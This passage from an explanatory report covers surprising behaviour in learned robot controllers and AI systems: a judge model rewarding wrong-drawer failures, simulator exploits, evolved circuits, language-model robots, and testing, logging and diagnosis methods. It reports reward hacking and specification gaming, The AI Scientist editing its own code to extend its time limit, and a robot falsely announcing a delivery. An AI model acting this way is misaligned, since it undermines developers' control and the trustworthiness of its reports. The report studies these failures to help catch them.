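The cause was the way Robometer scored failures. In most failed attempts the arm achieves very little and gets a low score, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. In an idealised form of training that penalises moving too far from the original controller, the new probability of an attempt is proportional to

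old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the judge's score and β sets how strongly training holds the controller to its old behaviour. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace, even if it scores no better than a success.

Suppose that 100 attempts consist of 17 successes, 14 wrong drawers and 69 other failures, and that higher scores double the weight of the first two groups. The weights become 34, 28 and 69, or about 26, 21 and 53 percent of the total. Successes and wrong drawers both become more common and other failures less common, much as in the experiment.

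The usual check on a judge, which compares its scores for a random success and a random failure, would have missed this. Robometer scored the success higher 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, which is little better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures had little effect on the overall figure because they made up only about 17 percent of all failures.

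The problem also occurred on a real arm. Over 120 attempts, the original controller opened the wrong drawer 8 percent of the time, and the controllers trained with Robometer did so 24 percent of the time. Their success rate also rose, from 11 to 18 percent, so a team that checked only for success would have seen only an improvement. The judge that ranked best in *RoboReward* caused the same problem in simulation.

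Luo and colleagues also found a way to predict the problem before training. A developer collects attempts by the untrained controller, sorts the failures by kind, and checks whether any kind scores above the attempts it could replace. The prediction held in all nine studies where they tried it. In a stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements of cubes would cause the problem. Training on that arrangement raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20 to 69 percent.

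The remedy was to have the judge score each attempt on altered images, with every object not named in the instruction put back where it started, so that the controller gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the real arm, controllers trained this way opened the wrong drawer 11 percent of the time. Making these images is easy in a simulator, which records the position of every object, but probably much harder for a team that trains directly on a real robot.

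### A flawed simulator

In 2020, OpenAI researchers published an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. An early version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps, which was the kind of inventiveness the researchers wanted.

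Other strategies relied on errors in the simulated physics. The simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so a seeker could climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at exactly the right angle to send it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it.

A controller that depends on a simulator error may fail badly in reality. In 1997, an engineer named Feldt used simulated evolution to design a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got near-perfect results. The controllers were producing forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

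A simulator that is itself a trained model has errors that no programmer put there, and a controller trained in it can learn to exploit them. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters' fireballs from forming, which does not work in the real game. These movements led to situations that were rare in the network's training data, where its predictions were wrong.

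Removing a restriction can also reveal behaviour that it had hidden. Simulations of humanoids usually restart when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time. In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed this limit while searching for as many ways of walking as possible, which they classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that at least one foot would have to touch the ground at some point. The humanoid fell over and moved along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. In 2015, a simulated six-legged robot had solved a similar problem by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

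### The physical surroundings

Training on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but anything in the room can then affect the score. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. A computer set the switches that connected the components on a circuit board. The researchers left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's rhythm, to encourage an unusual design. The score rewarded any output, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm.

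One circuit scored almost perfectly as an oscillator, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. It passed because the test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, during which the radio signal was steady enough. The circuit would presumably have failed the test if somebody had switched off the computers or moved it to another building.

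Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell two signals apart. It worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of one particular chip. They also describe an experiment in which researchers switched off the motor in a robot arm's gripper so that the arm could only push a box around. The arm still learned to grip the box, by striking it in a way that forced the gripper open and wedged the box between its fingers.

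### Whether more knowledgeable models avoid this

Foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data such as text from the internet, contain a great deal of information about what people want. Dharna and colleagues argue that this information has not solved the problem of such exploits and can "supercharge" it.

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, by rewarding it for what a language model rated as progress. The agent had to descend several levels and find a character called the Oracle. It succeeded an unprecedented 40 percent of the time, but without descending. On the first level, it killed and ate a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations that make monsters change their appearance at random. The software recorded a success when a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle. Earlier methods had never found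 this loophole, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance helped the agent explore further.

In another project, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments describing its simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The team solved this by showing the second model only the code. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, ran its own experiments under a two-hour limit. When an experiment took too long, the system edited its code to extend the limit to four hours.

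In a Minecraft experiment, a model trained on a huge collection of human play found a glitch that earned the reward for crafting an item without making it. A version trained further on the first few minutes of human games, when players usually craft basic tools properly, did not do this. Human examples can thus prevent a particular exploit if they show the right behaviour often enough. The general claim that prior knowledge "supercharges" cheating seems too strong, because nobody compared how often models with and without such knowledge cheat on the same tasks.

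### Robots run by language models

Some physical machines now use a language model to choose their actions. The model usually receives no reward while it controls the machine, so its mistakes come more from misjudging the machine's body and surroundings than from exploiting a flaw in a score.

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) connected language models to a small wheeled robot that looks like a robot vacuum cleaner. The model received camera images and a map, and chose actions such as driving, turning, taking a photograph or sending a message. The main task was to fetch butter for someone in an office, and the team also tested parts of the task separately. The best model completed 40 percent of the trials, compared with 95 percent for people using the same controls.

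During testing, models sometimes drove the robot down stairs. Telling them that the robot had wheels made them avoid stairs, but it did not prevent every fall. One model that tried to warn people about some stairs moved the robot closer to photograph them and drove it over the edge through poor control. Other failures were social. One model announced that the butter had arrived, then sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.

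In the strangest incident, early in development, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running low, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of mock error messages, psychiatric notes about "docking anxiety" and a musical about the dock. Later tests with newer models did not reproduce this behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed docking attempt. A hardware failure triggered the behaviour, but it came from the model, and replacing the model largely removed it. The success rates are rough because each model had only five trials per task, and the models are now more than a year old.

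*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed four programming tasks with a robot dog in under ten minutes. In 2025, a human team helped by an older Claude model had taken about three hours to complete the same tasks. Opus 4.7 still could not steer a beach ball back to the starting point. During the 2025 experiment, a runaway robot dog almost rammed one of the teams.

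Helpful additions can cause new mistakes. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the researchers drew a crosshair on the camera image of a real robot dog, and Claude Opus 4.6 used it to keep straight in a corridor. It then treated a small rubbish bin to the left of the crosshair as out of the way, though the bin was directly in front of the robot. The dog walked into the bin, got a leg caught and dragged it for a couple of metres until the researchers stopped the run. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target, an overturned table, reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until the researchers stopped it.

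Two capable parts can also work badly together. Berman and colleagues put language models in charge of a simulated arm and let them use MolmoAct, a separate model already trained to move it. On familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest language model in their tests, did worse than two older ones because it too often overruled MolmoAct's moves when they would have worked. On new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, its readiness to intervene was useful.

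### How common such surprises are

These anecdotes don't show how often unplanned behaviour occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened, and exploits that nobody noticed are missing too, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the stories suggest. Such a collection is not enough to support the claim by Dharna and colleagues that this kind of creativity is "the rule and not the exception".

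The cases show that certain mechanisms exist, and some, such as robots moving without using their feet, recur in unrelated projects. Measuring how often an exploit occurs requires repeating the training, as Luo and colleagues did. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures increased in all five of their main training runs with Robometer. But that rate applies to one task and one judge, and a developer with a different robot would have to measure it again.

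### Surprises that prove valuable

The same process can produce something better than anyone had planned. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some experts thought that the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake. Colleagues in DeepMind's London office spent an hour or two trying to work out what the program was doing. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players have since adopted ideas from AlphaGo and its successors.

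AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, reinforcing whatever helped it win. The boat learned to circle in the lagoon in much the same way. But winning was exactly what AlphaGo's developers wanted, and the rules of Go are complete, so the program could practise under every constraint that would apply in a real match. An unexpected way of scoring well therefore had to be a good way of playing. Robots rarely have such a complete reward or set of rules, so a surprising success needs closer inspection.

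Even so, some odd behaviour in physical robots has turned out well. Watson and Ficici used artificial evolution to set the connections between two light sensors and two wheels in small robots meant to drive towards a lamp. The textbook solution steers smoothly towards the light, but many of the evolved robots approached it in a series of seemingly wasteful spins. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, when the textbook design could not correct its course in time. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to get them stuck in corners. Unlike the maker of Ronald and Sipper's imaginary litter robot, the researchers could explain the strange routes. Spinning works with a wider range of connection strengths than smooth steering, which needs them to be delicately balanced.

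A learned controller can also perform well on average but have thin safety margins. Diplodocus, a program that Meta built for the strategy game Diplomacy, often played Germany with a fleet and left its western border weak. This worked very well as long as France did not attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thought copying it would probably improve human players' average results, but disliked the idea of throwing away a good game. A developer might accept that risk in a game but not in a vehicle, so whether to keep an unplanned behaviour is a separate question from whether it works well on average.

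### Checks before the first run

- Ask the people who operate or repair the machine what they would never do with each motor, coil or valve. Block those actions outside the learned controller, and check that it cannot get the same effect in another way.
- Calculate the reward for standing still, falling over, and repeating the most profitable step for ever. If any of these comes close to the reward for doing the task, change the reward. Pay particular attention to anything that pays out again after a reset, like the targets in the lagoon.
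- If a person or model will judge the attempts, look at them from a second angle. Score a sample of the untrained controller's failures by kind, and find out which ones the judge likes.
- Test the simulator with extreme forces, fast movements and objects pushed into corners. Treat a near-perfect score early in training as a probable error.
- Before removing a time limit, fall limit or boundary, consider what it may have been preventing besides the problem it was meant for.
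- Measure success with an instrument that plays no part in the reward, and for longer than the scored period. Repeat the measurement in another room and on another copy of the machine.
- Decide how much a rare disaster should count against a good average, and put that into the reward or into a fixed limit.
- Tell a language model what body it controls, but do not rely on the description to keep a robot off the stairs. Try a failed charger, a reflection and a missing person while somebody stands by to stop the machine.

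## Testing so that unexpected behaviour shows, and recording it

After those checks, somebody has to switch the machine on. How much the developers learn from a run depends largely on what they decide beforehand and what they write down afterwards. A sensible order is:

1. List the ways the machine could hurt someone or break something, including ways that don't require any part to fail.
2. Before each run, write down what the machine should do and how long it should take. An odd movement is easy to excuse after the fact.
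3. Start in easy conditions and widen them one at a time, for instance by changing the light, the load or the speed. Then combine them, because some faults appear only when two things happen at once.
4. Give one person a simple way to stop the machine that doesn't depend on the learned controller or a network, and try it at the start of every session. Work out what stopping does, too. It is safe for an arm on a table, but not for a drone in the air.
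5. Watch the machine as well as its score. The researchers whose StarCraft agents ran away from the battle were happy with the rising reward until they looked at the screen.
6. Log every anomaly before anyone judges it. Record the conditions, the software and controller versions, what the team expected, the commands and the actual movement. Cowling could rule out the motors because the log held both commands and movements.

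### Hazards without a fault

Lists of hazards usually start from parts that can break, which ISO 26262 covers for cars. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm done by a car in which nothing is broken. The cause of such harm is a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the specification left something out or that the technology can't do what the task requires. The standard's 2021 draft gives the example of a car that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified what it should do. The draft also states that all this applies to systems that use machine learning.

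An insufficiency can stay hidden until a condition triggers it, such as a passenger opening a door and blocking a sensor's view. Adding a duplicate part doesn't help, because a second camera of the same type has the same weakness as the first, as the software company itemis points out in its guide to the standard.

The standard sorts situations by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

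| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A dry road in daylight. Test it again after changes. | Harmless, but nobody can tell that in advance. |
| Hazardous | Ice on a sensor. Improve the design, tighten the specification or restrict where the car may drive. | Nobody has thought of it yet. Search for it through analysis, simulation and driving. |

Testing is meant to shrink the set of hazardous situations that the team doesn't know about. Once the team discovers one, it can change the car or its operating limits to make the situation harmless or keep the car away from it. Before release, the team must also show that the risk from the situations still unknown meets a criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists real-world exploration and long fleet tests as the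 recommended ways to show this, followed by monitoring once the cars are in use. Nobody can measure the unknown situations directly, so the team has to rely on estimates of what remains, using methods such as Good–Turing.

*When and How Severely* (2026) applies the standard to a learned driving controller by working out how much sensor noise the controller can tolerate. A single limit for all six driving scenarios was stricter than necessary in four, so the paper recommends a separate limit for each scenario. It also recommends a cap on the share of severe failures, because disturbances that push the car equally far off its path on average can differ widely in how many of the resulting failures are severe.

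### How much simulation can find

Simulation is an inexpensive way to look for unknown hazards if the machine's bugs appear there. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues expected that most bugs would not appear in simulation. They examined ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that runs on more than a million drones, model planes and other vehicles.

The team used keywords to narrow 29,081 recorded code changes down to 333 likely bug fixes. Two researchers judged each one independently, and a third person settled disagreements, which left 228. The team then worked out what it would take to trigger and notice each bug.

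Only 10 of the 228 bugs required physical hardware. Another 13 required events to happen at the same time, and 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind or a person to throw the plane into the air. At least 183 bugs, or 80 percent, needed none of these. Settings mattered more, since 81 bugs appeared only in particular configurations. A team that simulates only the default setup could miss a third of the bugs.

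Six bugs crashed the program or probably would have, while 205 changed how the vehicle behaved, so waiting for crashes would have revealed very little. To catch the bugs that changed behaviour, Timperley and colleagues wrote a tool that specifies what must be true before and after each command, and how long the command may take. For example, after the command to "arm" a drone, which allows its motors to turn, the drone must be armed. When the tool sent a drone the commands arm, arm, disarm and arm, the last one had no effect because the repeated command at the start had left the drone unable to arm again. In another case, a missing line of code made a disarmed drone arm itself and spin a motor when it received the command to open its parachute.

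A smaller study from 2017 had similar results. Sotiropoulos and colleagues analysed 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor robot navigation and, according to Timperley and colleagues, found that many could be reproduced with only a crude simulation of the surroundings. But simulation helps only if somebody runs the right case. After the ExoMars lander crashed in October 2016, at a cost of about $350 million, investigators simulated the same conditions and reproduced the crash.

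The 80 percent figure is not a forecast for a machine with a learned controller. ArduPilot has a fairly simple control loop. Simple bugs may also be over-represented because they are the easiest to report and fix. The researchers mostly read the code changes and ran only some of the faulty versions. A trained model can also react to details that a simulator leaves out or gets wrong, such as the lighting in Cowling's tests.

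### Searching for bad scenarios automatically

Few of ArduPilot's bugs depended on the surroundings, but the surroundings are the main difficulty for a car in traffic. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) automates the search for situations that cause trouble. It uses a "fuzzer", a program that tests another program by feeding it many altered inputs. Each input here is a simulated drive.

DriveFuzz starts with a map and two points on it. It adds vehicles, pedestrians and invisible slippery patches, and changes the weather. Some of the other road users obey the traffic rules, while others travel blindly in a straight line. The tool reports misbehaviour if the car crashes, breaks a traffic rule or gets stuck. If none of these happens, it scores the quality of the driving, including how hard the car accelerated, and bases further scenarios on those that made the driving worse. It can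 therefore follow small signs of bad driving towards a serious failure, whereas a purely random search would get no guidance from a drive without a crash.

The search found 17 new bugs in Autoware and 13 in Behavior Agent, a driving system that comes with the simulator CARLA. It also found three in CARLA itself, so a team should check whether a simulated failure comes from the simulator before changing the car. Developers had confirmed 10 of the bugs by the time of publication. DriveFuzz only sets up the scene and monitors the car, without reading its code, so the method suits a neural network that nobody can read. It needs a definition of bad driving, and traffic law supplies much of that, but there is no equivalent law for a kitchen robot.

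### When nobody can say what is right

In testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides whether a result is correct. Robot tests often lack a good one. When a robot fails to reach its goal, the robot may be at fault, or the task may have been impossible, such as fetching a cup from a shelf its arm can't reach. Recording both cases as "failed" makes a good controller look bad and may send a developer looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

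One option is to use only tasks that somebody has shown to be possible. Kim and colleagues chose pairs of points between which the simulator guarantees a route, although a stationary vehicle added later could in principle still block it. A person can also check that a task is possible by attempting it with the robot's own controls, as people did in Butter-Bench. It is also worth including a few impossible tasks on purpose and recording that the robot should stay still, a test that some versions of GR00T would have failed.

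Testers can also compare two runs instead of judging one. If someone changes "pick the apple" to "grab the apple", the robot should move in much the same way, and testers can check this without knowing the ideal movement. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) applied this method, called metamorphic testing, to five learned controllers and two simulated robots in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*. They took 1,864 runs that had passed a conventional goal check and made five altered versions of each, 9,320 in all. Three alterations should leave the robot's path much the same: a synonym in the instruction, an extra object, and slightly different lighting. The fourth, "don't pick the apple", should change the path. The fifth was to move the apple, which should change the path roughly in proportion to the distance the apple moved.

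To compare two paths, they used the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, this is the length of the shortest leash that will do. They tried three tolerances and also ran the goal check on every altered version:

| Tolerance | Only the comparison raised an alarm | Both raised an alarm | Only the goal check raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
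| Strict (10 cm) | 3,527 | 3,655 | 640 |
| Medium (20 cm) | 1,991 | 2,519 | 1,776 |
| Loose (30 cm) | 882 | 1,418 | 2,877 |

Two experts watched a sample of 192 failures. The goal check had mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the comparison had also caught collisions, jerky movements and needless detours, which a goal check misses if the apple ends up in the right place.

The total number of alarms is a poor measure of how badly the robots behaved. Valle and colleagues set the tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances they saw in preliminary tests, so they could expect alarms in about 80, 50 and 20 percent of cases. The actual rates were 77, 48 and 25 percent. The extra object caused the most alarms for most models and tasks, but it stood only 10 centimetres from the target, and an arm that swings wide of it may just be avoiding a collision. A team could set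 a better tolerance by repeating the unaltered test 20 times and measuring how much the path varies between runs.

Comparison also can't detect consistent errors. A robot that opens the wrong drawer every time would pass, so the goal check is still necessary.

Other recent projects use AI to judge test results. *VISOR* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text as the oracle for robot tests, and *MANGO* (2026) uses several AI agents to generate oracles for learned robot controllers. This could save a lot of work, but a team should first check how well the AI detects each kind of failure, because Robometer looked accurate overall yet gave high scores when the drawer was wrong.

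### Mars Pathfinder's resets

Even when a test reveals an anomaly, the team may not be able to explain it. NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed in July 1997, and within weeks its computer was repeatedly resetting itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the software team, writes in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997) that the team saw the problem before landing, tried to track it down and couldn't reproduce it. They gave it a lower priority than the entry and landing software, and then ran out of time. His account differs from the common story that engineers saw the problem before launch and ignored it.

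The cause was a conflict between tasks on a single processor. Eight times a second, a high-priority task had to hand out data from the spacecraft's instruments. To pass data to the low-priority weather task, it needed a lock that only one task could hold at a time. Occasionally the weather task was holding the lock when medium-priority tasks interrupted it. The high-priority task then had to wait for the weather task, which had to wait for the medium-priority ones. Engineers call this a priority inversion. Another task checked whether the data had gone out on time and reset the computer if it had not. A reset lost no data already collected, but it postponed the rest of the day's work to the next day.

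The fault appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data while the medium-priority tasks were very busy. The team had tested up to the best data rates they thought possible, but the real rates from the surface were higher. Another engineer on the project told McHale (1997), in *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch*, that the tests had run every task at high rates, but not all at once. Timing faults can survive a lot of testing. One appeared in flight in the Remote Agent, NASA's autonomous spacecraft controller, after about 300 hours of system tests.

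The engineers found the cause with a logging tool they had deliberately left in the flight software. It recorded which tasks ran and when. This produced too much data to send to Earth, so they ran the same software in the laboratory and repeated the day's activities with the log running. The reset occurred in less than 18 hours. Reeves says the cause was then obvious, and that they could never have found it without such tools.

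The team fixed this by switching on an option that raises a low-priority task to the priority of whichever task is waiting for it. The option affected every lock of the same kind, so the team checked for side effects through analysis and extensive testing before sending the change to Mars.

Reeves's article *Priority Inversion* (1999) repeats the claim that "We had our priorities right", and this seems fair. The team had designed the spacecraft to survive resets, even several during its descent, while a fault in the landing software could have ended the mission. But this only justifies fixing the landing software first. An anomaly that nobody can reproduce should stay open in the log, however low its priority, and it needs a particularly full record because the next person to see it may have no other clue.

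### Labels that mislead

People can also mislabel records. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It’s Not a Bug, It’s a Feature*, read 7,401 resolved reports from five Java software projects and compared each label with what the developers had done. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8 percent had led to something else, such as a new feature or a correction to the documentation. As a result, 39 percent of the files marked as defective had never had a bug.

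The true share of wrong labels may be higher. One researcher classified all the reports, and a second re-examined only the 3,093 that the first considered mislabelled, without seeing the first one's classifications. They agreed on 94 percent of these, but nobody checked the other reports for wrong labels that the first researcher had missed.

A team that counts 100 bugs in such a database may really have about 66. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit still holds if the number of bugs is overestimated, but the error matters more when the team decides where to look for bugs. When Herzig and colleagues corrected the labels, 16 to 40 percent of the files that had seemed most prone to defects, depending on the project, no longer belonged in that group.

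The available labels seem to have affected how accurately reports were classified. Two of the projects used a database with few default categories besides bugs and feature requests, and 57 and 60 percent of their feature requests were misclassified. In the three projects with more categories, at most 9 percent were. An anomaly log should therefore include a "not yet judged" category and keep the description of the behaviour separate from the judgement about it. If the log had listed Cowling's arm under "motor fault" on the first day, a technician might have replaced several working motors.

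### How much to write down

If people log only what they are sure about, they will miss tendencies that show up as many small incidents. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a format for the reports that new laws in California and New York require AI companies to write about the risks of models they use internally. They recommend that a report include any incident in which a model tried something unauthorised, acquired resources unexpectedly or behaved strangely enough to deserve investigation. They write that the threshold "should be deliberately low" because the aim is to find possible warning signs, not only confirmed cases.

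The guide's section on misbehaviour by models covers only cases in which a model intentionally works against its developer's wishes, and leaves out bugs and failures of ability. That makes sense for a report to a regulator, but whoever keeps a prototype's log would have to decide what the model intended, which is often the hardest question, before writing anything down. It is better to log everything in one place and sort it later.

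A low threshold takes more time because there are more alarms to review. In the robot experiments by Valle and colleagues, tightening the tolerance from 30 to 10 centimetres roughly quadrupled the alarms that the goal check did not confirm, from 882 to 3,527. Their experts each took about an hour and a half to annotate 192 failures. At that pace, each expert would need about 7 hours for 882 alarms and about 28 for 3,527. Herzig and colleagues needed four minutes per report, a rate at which 3,527 alarms would take 235 hours.

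The stricter setting raised 4,882 more alarms, of which 2,237 (46 percent) coincided with a failure that the goal check had found. The goal check failed 46 percent of all the altered runs, so picking extra runs at random would have caught these failures just as well. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to clumsy or dangerous movements that the goal check can't detect, but only a person watching the videos could tell.

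These burdens come from reading entries, since recording them automatically takes almost no work. A team can therefore set a low threshold for recording and a higher one for review. Somebody should immediately review anything that could have injured a person and any kind of anomaly that keeps recurring. Delaney and colleagues likewise want the depth of a report to match the risk, so that a routine quarterly report can largely repeat the last one.

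Reviewing a random sample of the remaining entries shows whether the higher threshold is set correctly. If 2 out of 50 sampled entries matter, a backlog of 1,000 probably contains about 40 more, and the team should review more of it.

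## Finding out whether an anomaly is a fault or a learned disposition

When a reviewer picks an anomaly out of the log, the team has to find its cause, which is hard to tell from the symptom alone. Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems*, recreated 23 known bugs on a food delivery system with two wheeled robots and an arm. In 12 of the 23, a robot or the arm stayed still, stopped suddenly or got stuck. The causes included a damaged radar, an unplugged cable, a speed setting too low to overcome friction under a heavy load, and a safety margin so wide that the robot treated an open doorway as too narrow. None of the 23 bugs involved a learned controller. A learned controller adds other possible causes, such as the idle openings in Cowling's recordings.

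### Six steps

1. Reproduce the anomaly with the same machine, software and settings, and count how often it occurs. A learned controller can act differently in the same situation. By the rule of three, the team needs about 60 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing an anomaly that occurs in 5 percent of them.
2. Swap one component at a time. Run the same controller on a second machine, and a different controller on the first. An anomaly that moves with the controller probably comes from training. If it stays with the machine, it probably comes from the hardware or the code around the controller.
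3. Compare earlier and later versions. If 64 software changes separate a good version from a bad one, the team can test the version halfway between them, discard the half that can't contain the cause, and repeat. Six rounds are enough to find a single guilty change. For a learned controller, compare copies saved at different points in training.
4. Vary the situation. Change the task, the objects, the wording or the place, and see whether the same tendency returns in another form.
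5. Audit the reward and the training data. Compare the scores of attempts with and without the suspect behaviour, and look for examples of it in the recordings.
6. Predict a new case, write the prediction down, and check it. If Diffusion Policy froze because the idle openings outlasted the movement it predicts at once, as Cowling suspects, a model that predicts 3.3 seconds should also start to freeze after training on recordings with four idle seconds.

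Each cause tends to leave a different pattern:

| Step | Implementation fault | Wrong objective | Gap between training and the world | Learned disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Often needs one machine, setting or moment | Occurs in training too, with a high reward | Occurs in the real world but rarely in simulation | Occurs on every copy at a similar rate |
| Swap components | Stays with the faulty part | Moves with the controller | Fades when real conditions match those in training | Moves with the controller |
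| Compare versions | Starts with a change to code, settings or hardware | Grows as training raises the reward | Starts with a new place, sensor or body | Grows during training and may pass to later models |
| Vary the situation | Depends on technical details such as load or timing | Appears wherever the same shortcut pays | Gets worse as conditions depart from training | Returns in other tasks and forms |
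| Audit reward and data | Finds nothing relevant | Finds a high score for the wrong result | Finds that the condition is rare or missing | Finds something that favoured the habit, perhaps in only one part of training |
| Predict a new case | The same part fails under another controller | Retraining with a corrected reward ends it | Retraining with the missing condition ends it | It appears in a setting that nobody has tried |

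Real cases often fit more than one column, and several causes can contribute to one kind of failure, as they did when Waymo's cars passed school buses.

Swapping controllers is usually the most informative step for a physical machine. Suppose a delivery robot veers left in 18 of 20 runs. A second robot with a copy of its controller veers left in 17 of 20, but the first robot does so in only 1 of 20 with last month's controller. The new controller is then the likely cause. It could still cause the veering only in combination with something both robots share, such as a badly aligned camera mount, so it would be worth testing a third robot with a different mount.

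### Which records help

Swapping parts takes time, but good records can narrow the search first. Song and colleagues asked five graduate students to diagnose all 23 bugs, with up to three hours for each. The students began with logs, which are each program's record of its own events. If they got stuck, they could use traces, which link the messages and actions that a single request sets off in different programs. They could then ask for trajectories, which show the robot's path on a map of its surroundings.

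| Records available | Diagnoses completed | Share of all 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 28 | 24 percent |
| Logs and traces | 77 | 67 percent |
| Logs, traces and trajectories | 84 | 73 percent |

Of the 84 successful diagnoses, students completed 49 after getting the traces and another 7 after getting the trajectories. The success rate rose by about 43 percentage points with traces and 6 with trajectories. The study's abstract gives the improvements in success rate as 58.33 and 8.33 percent, but those figures are shares of the 84 successful diagnoses.

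These gains may overstate how much the traces help, because every student saw the records in the same order and no comparison group spent the extra time on logs alone. The trajectories could help with only the 38 hardest attempts, since only those remained. A fairer test would give different students different records from the start.

A trace helped in one case where a robot moved clumsily although every program's log looked normal. It showed that speed commands were going straight to the wheels, bypassing the program that smooths them. Trajectories helped three of the five students with the doorway by showing them the robot's estimate of the space it needed.

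A robot wobbled as it moved because its software contained the wrong centre of mass, a common mistake when a team moves software to a robot with, say, its battery in a different place. None of the students diagnosed the fault, as the records contained no obvious anomaly and they didn't know how the centre of mass affects balance. A developer could easily mistake such a wobble for a quirk of a learned controller, so it makes sense to ask a mechanical engineer to check the robot's physical description first.

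### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one of the most complete public diagnoses of a learned habit. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases didn't look alarming, but mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for a cause.

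The first clue was that the mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

The instructions alone could have caused that. The Nerdy personality's instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and a model can follow such instructions without a learned tendency to mention goblins. If the instructions were the whole cause, removing them would have stopped the behaviour.

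The habit of using creature words had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without those words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, we would expect it to favour the answers that mention them in roughly half the datasets, so 76.2 percent is suggestive. But the figure doesn't show how large the preference was. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. Replacing only the word "goblin" in each answer with a duller word and scoring the answer again would test this.

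OpenAI then measured how the habit developed during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only when the instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them, from a much lower starting point. The training had therefore changed the model's behaviour beyond the setting in which it was rewarded.

Later training could strengthen the habit. Developers often use a model's own answers as training examples, so an answer that mentions goblins may teach the next version to mention them more often. OpenAI found many such answers in the training data for GPT-5.5. It also found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, which a search for "goblin" alone would have missed.

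GPT-5.5 provided a further, unplanned test. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. The personality's instructions therefore can't explain the whole habit.

The goblins were a learned disposition that began with a flaw in a reward. Deciding whether an anomaly is a fault or a disposition is therefore as much about where to intervene as about what happened. Correcting the reward, like correcting OpenVLA's bad data, helps only models trained afterwards.

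### Faults that look like a change of character

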